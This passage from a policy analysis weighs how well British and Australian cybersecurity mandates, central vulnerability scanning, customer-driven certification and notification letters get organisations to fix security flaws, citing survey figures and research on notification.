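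The Foundation found that about 24% of makers had a reporting policy in 2023 and 36% had one in 2024, the year the law took effect. That was the largest rise since the surveys began, but almost two-thirds still had none. The survey covers makers around the world, some of which don't sell in Britain. Others may sell there through online marketplaces and expect nobody to check whether they comply.

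The code took about five and a half years to become enforceable law. If the Cyber Resilience Pledge, launched in July 2026, took as long to become law, companies would face binding duties around the start of 2032.

### Public bodies that miss their own deadlines

Mandates don't guarantee compliance either. Australia requires its government agencies to apply the Essential Eight, a set of controls that includes patching, multi-factor authentication and backups. Since July 2022, agencies have had to reach at least the second level of ASD's maturity scale on all eight controls. ASD's annual reports on government security show that 25% of agencies met that standard in 2023 and 15% in 2024.

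The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the agencies' security got worse, because ASD made the controls harder to meet in November 2023, in part by asking for critical flaws in internet-facing services to be fixed within 48 hours. But even before the change, three-quarters of agencies were breaking a rule that applied to all of them. Agencies that miss the target don't pay a fine, and they mostly assess themselves. Australia's national auditor has found that some rated themselves too highly.

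British departments have done no better on their most important systems. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent reviewers had examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in basic controls. Departments also had at least 228 old systems that were difficult to secure, and the government didn't know how vulnerable they were. Departments had ample official instruction, but they lacked staff and money, and some depended on systems that would take years to replace.

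This evidence is mostly about the public sector, where a fine would only move taxpayers' money from one department to another. A private company has more to fear from a penalty. The consultant Florian Pouchet told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature. This fits the case for regulation, but regulated companies such as banks may also have better security because they are richer and have had more practice at dealing with attacks.

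### What central monitoring achieved

In October 2026 Narayan said the central service that scans public bodies' systems for weaknesses had helped cut the time to fix them "from 50 days to just eight", Muncaster reported.

Narayan's figure of eight days is the median time to fix weaknesses in domain names, which can often be corrected in minutes once the right person knows about them. Installing a missing update may take longer because it may need testing and a restart. The fall from 53 days to 32 for other weaknesses, a cut of about 40%, is therefore a better guide to what monitoring might do for the flaws that AI models find, and it is still a good result.

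The comparison is between two dates, with no control group, so other improvements in government IT may have contributed. The comparison is interesting because the organisations receiving these alerts were already subject to the same general advice. The service added a message about a fault on a specific system and a person who would ask about it again.

No British company gets the same treatment from the state. Early Warning is the closest equivalent, but it covers only companies that register and leaves them to decide how to respond. The NCSC could scan companies' internet-facing systems for the flaws attackers are using and write to the owners of vulnerable systems, as CISA does in the United States. The NCSC would need staff to follow up, and some companies would object to being scanned by part of an intelligence agency, but it wouldn't need to impose any new duty on them.

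### Customers, senders and reminders

Customers already enforce some of the government's advice. In the year to June 2026, applicants for about 29% of certificates said that a customer, regulator, insurer, grant provider or contract required it, according to CyberSmart. Applicants for the other 71% gave voluntary reasons. The most common was to give customers confidence, which accounted for 40% of all certificates, so customers probably influence more than 29%.

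There are faint signs that more companies are requiring their suppliers to get certified. From October 2025 to June 2026, companies obtained 4,482 certificates because a commercial contract required one, 21% more than in the same nine months a year earlier. Growth the year before had been 15%. Faster growth would be expected if large companies had passed the ministers' request on to their suppliers. However, the extra growth is only about 200 certificates, and the figures stop just before the Pledge launched. The effect on small suppliers over the next year will be a much better test of the Pledge than the number of companies that sign it.

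The evidence on who should send the advice is mixed. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) describes campaigns in which large companies send their suppliers security advice on behalf of Britain's regional cyber resilience centres, which help small businesses. It reports that 23% of those who responded later registered with a centre. A small business may well listen to its accountant or biggest customer before a minister. But the 23% excludes everyone who didn't respond, and registering with a centre doesn't in itself fix any vulnerabilities.

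*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) found no clear benefit from a better-known sender. The researchers reported infected websites in the name of a private individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation, and recipients cleaned up at similar rates. In the German experiment the sender did seem to matter, perhaps because legal researchers were more believable on a question of law. A trusted sender may be most useful when the recipient can't easily check the claim.

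In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of organisations about several kinds of fault, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Detailed messages sent directly worked better than warnings passed through national cyber security agencies. Most recipients still did nothing, and many who acted fixed only some of their systems. Repeating the message didn't help. Vasek and Moore had already found that a second notice from another source made no difference.

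The British monitoring service does seem to get results by following up. This may be because a central government team can find out who is responsible for a system and telephone that person's manager, whereas a university's second email goes to the same neglected inbox as the first.

By these standards, the April letter had little chance of changing what most companies do. It came from senior ministers, which may have got it onto some boards' agendas, and it named concrete steps such as getting a certificate. But it went to everyone, told no company about a fault in its own systems, and mentioned no penalty. The government could make later warnings more effective by telling companies which of their systems are exposed, and by asking its own suppliers for proof that they have fixed any exposed systems. Some companies would still not act. In the most successful group of the German experiment,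 almost a quarter of owners left the fault in place after a letter told them they were breaking the law.
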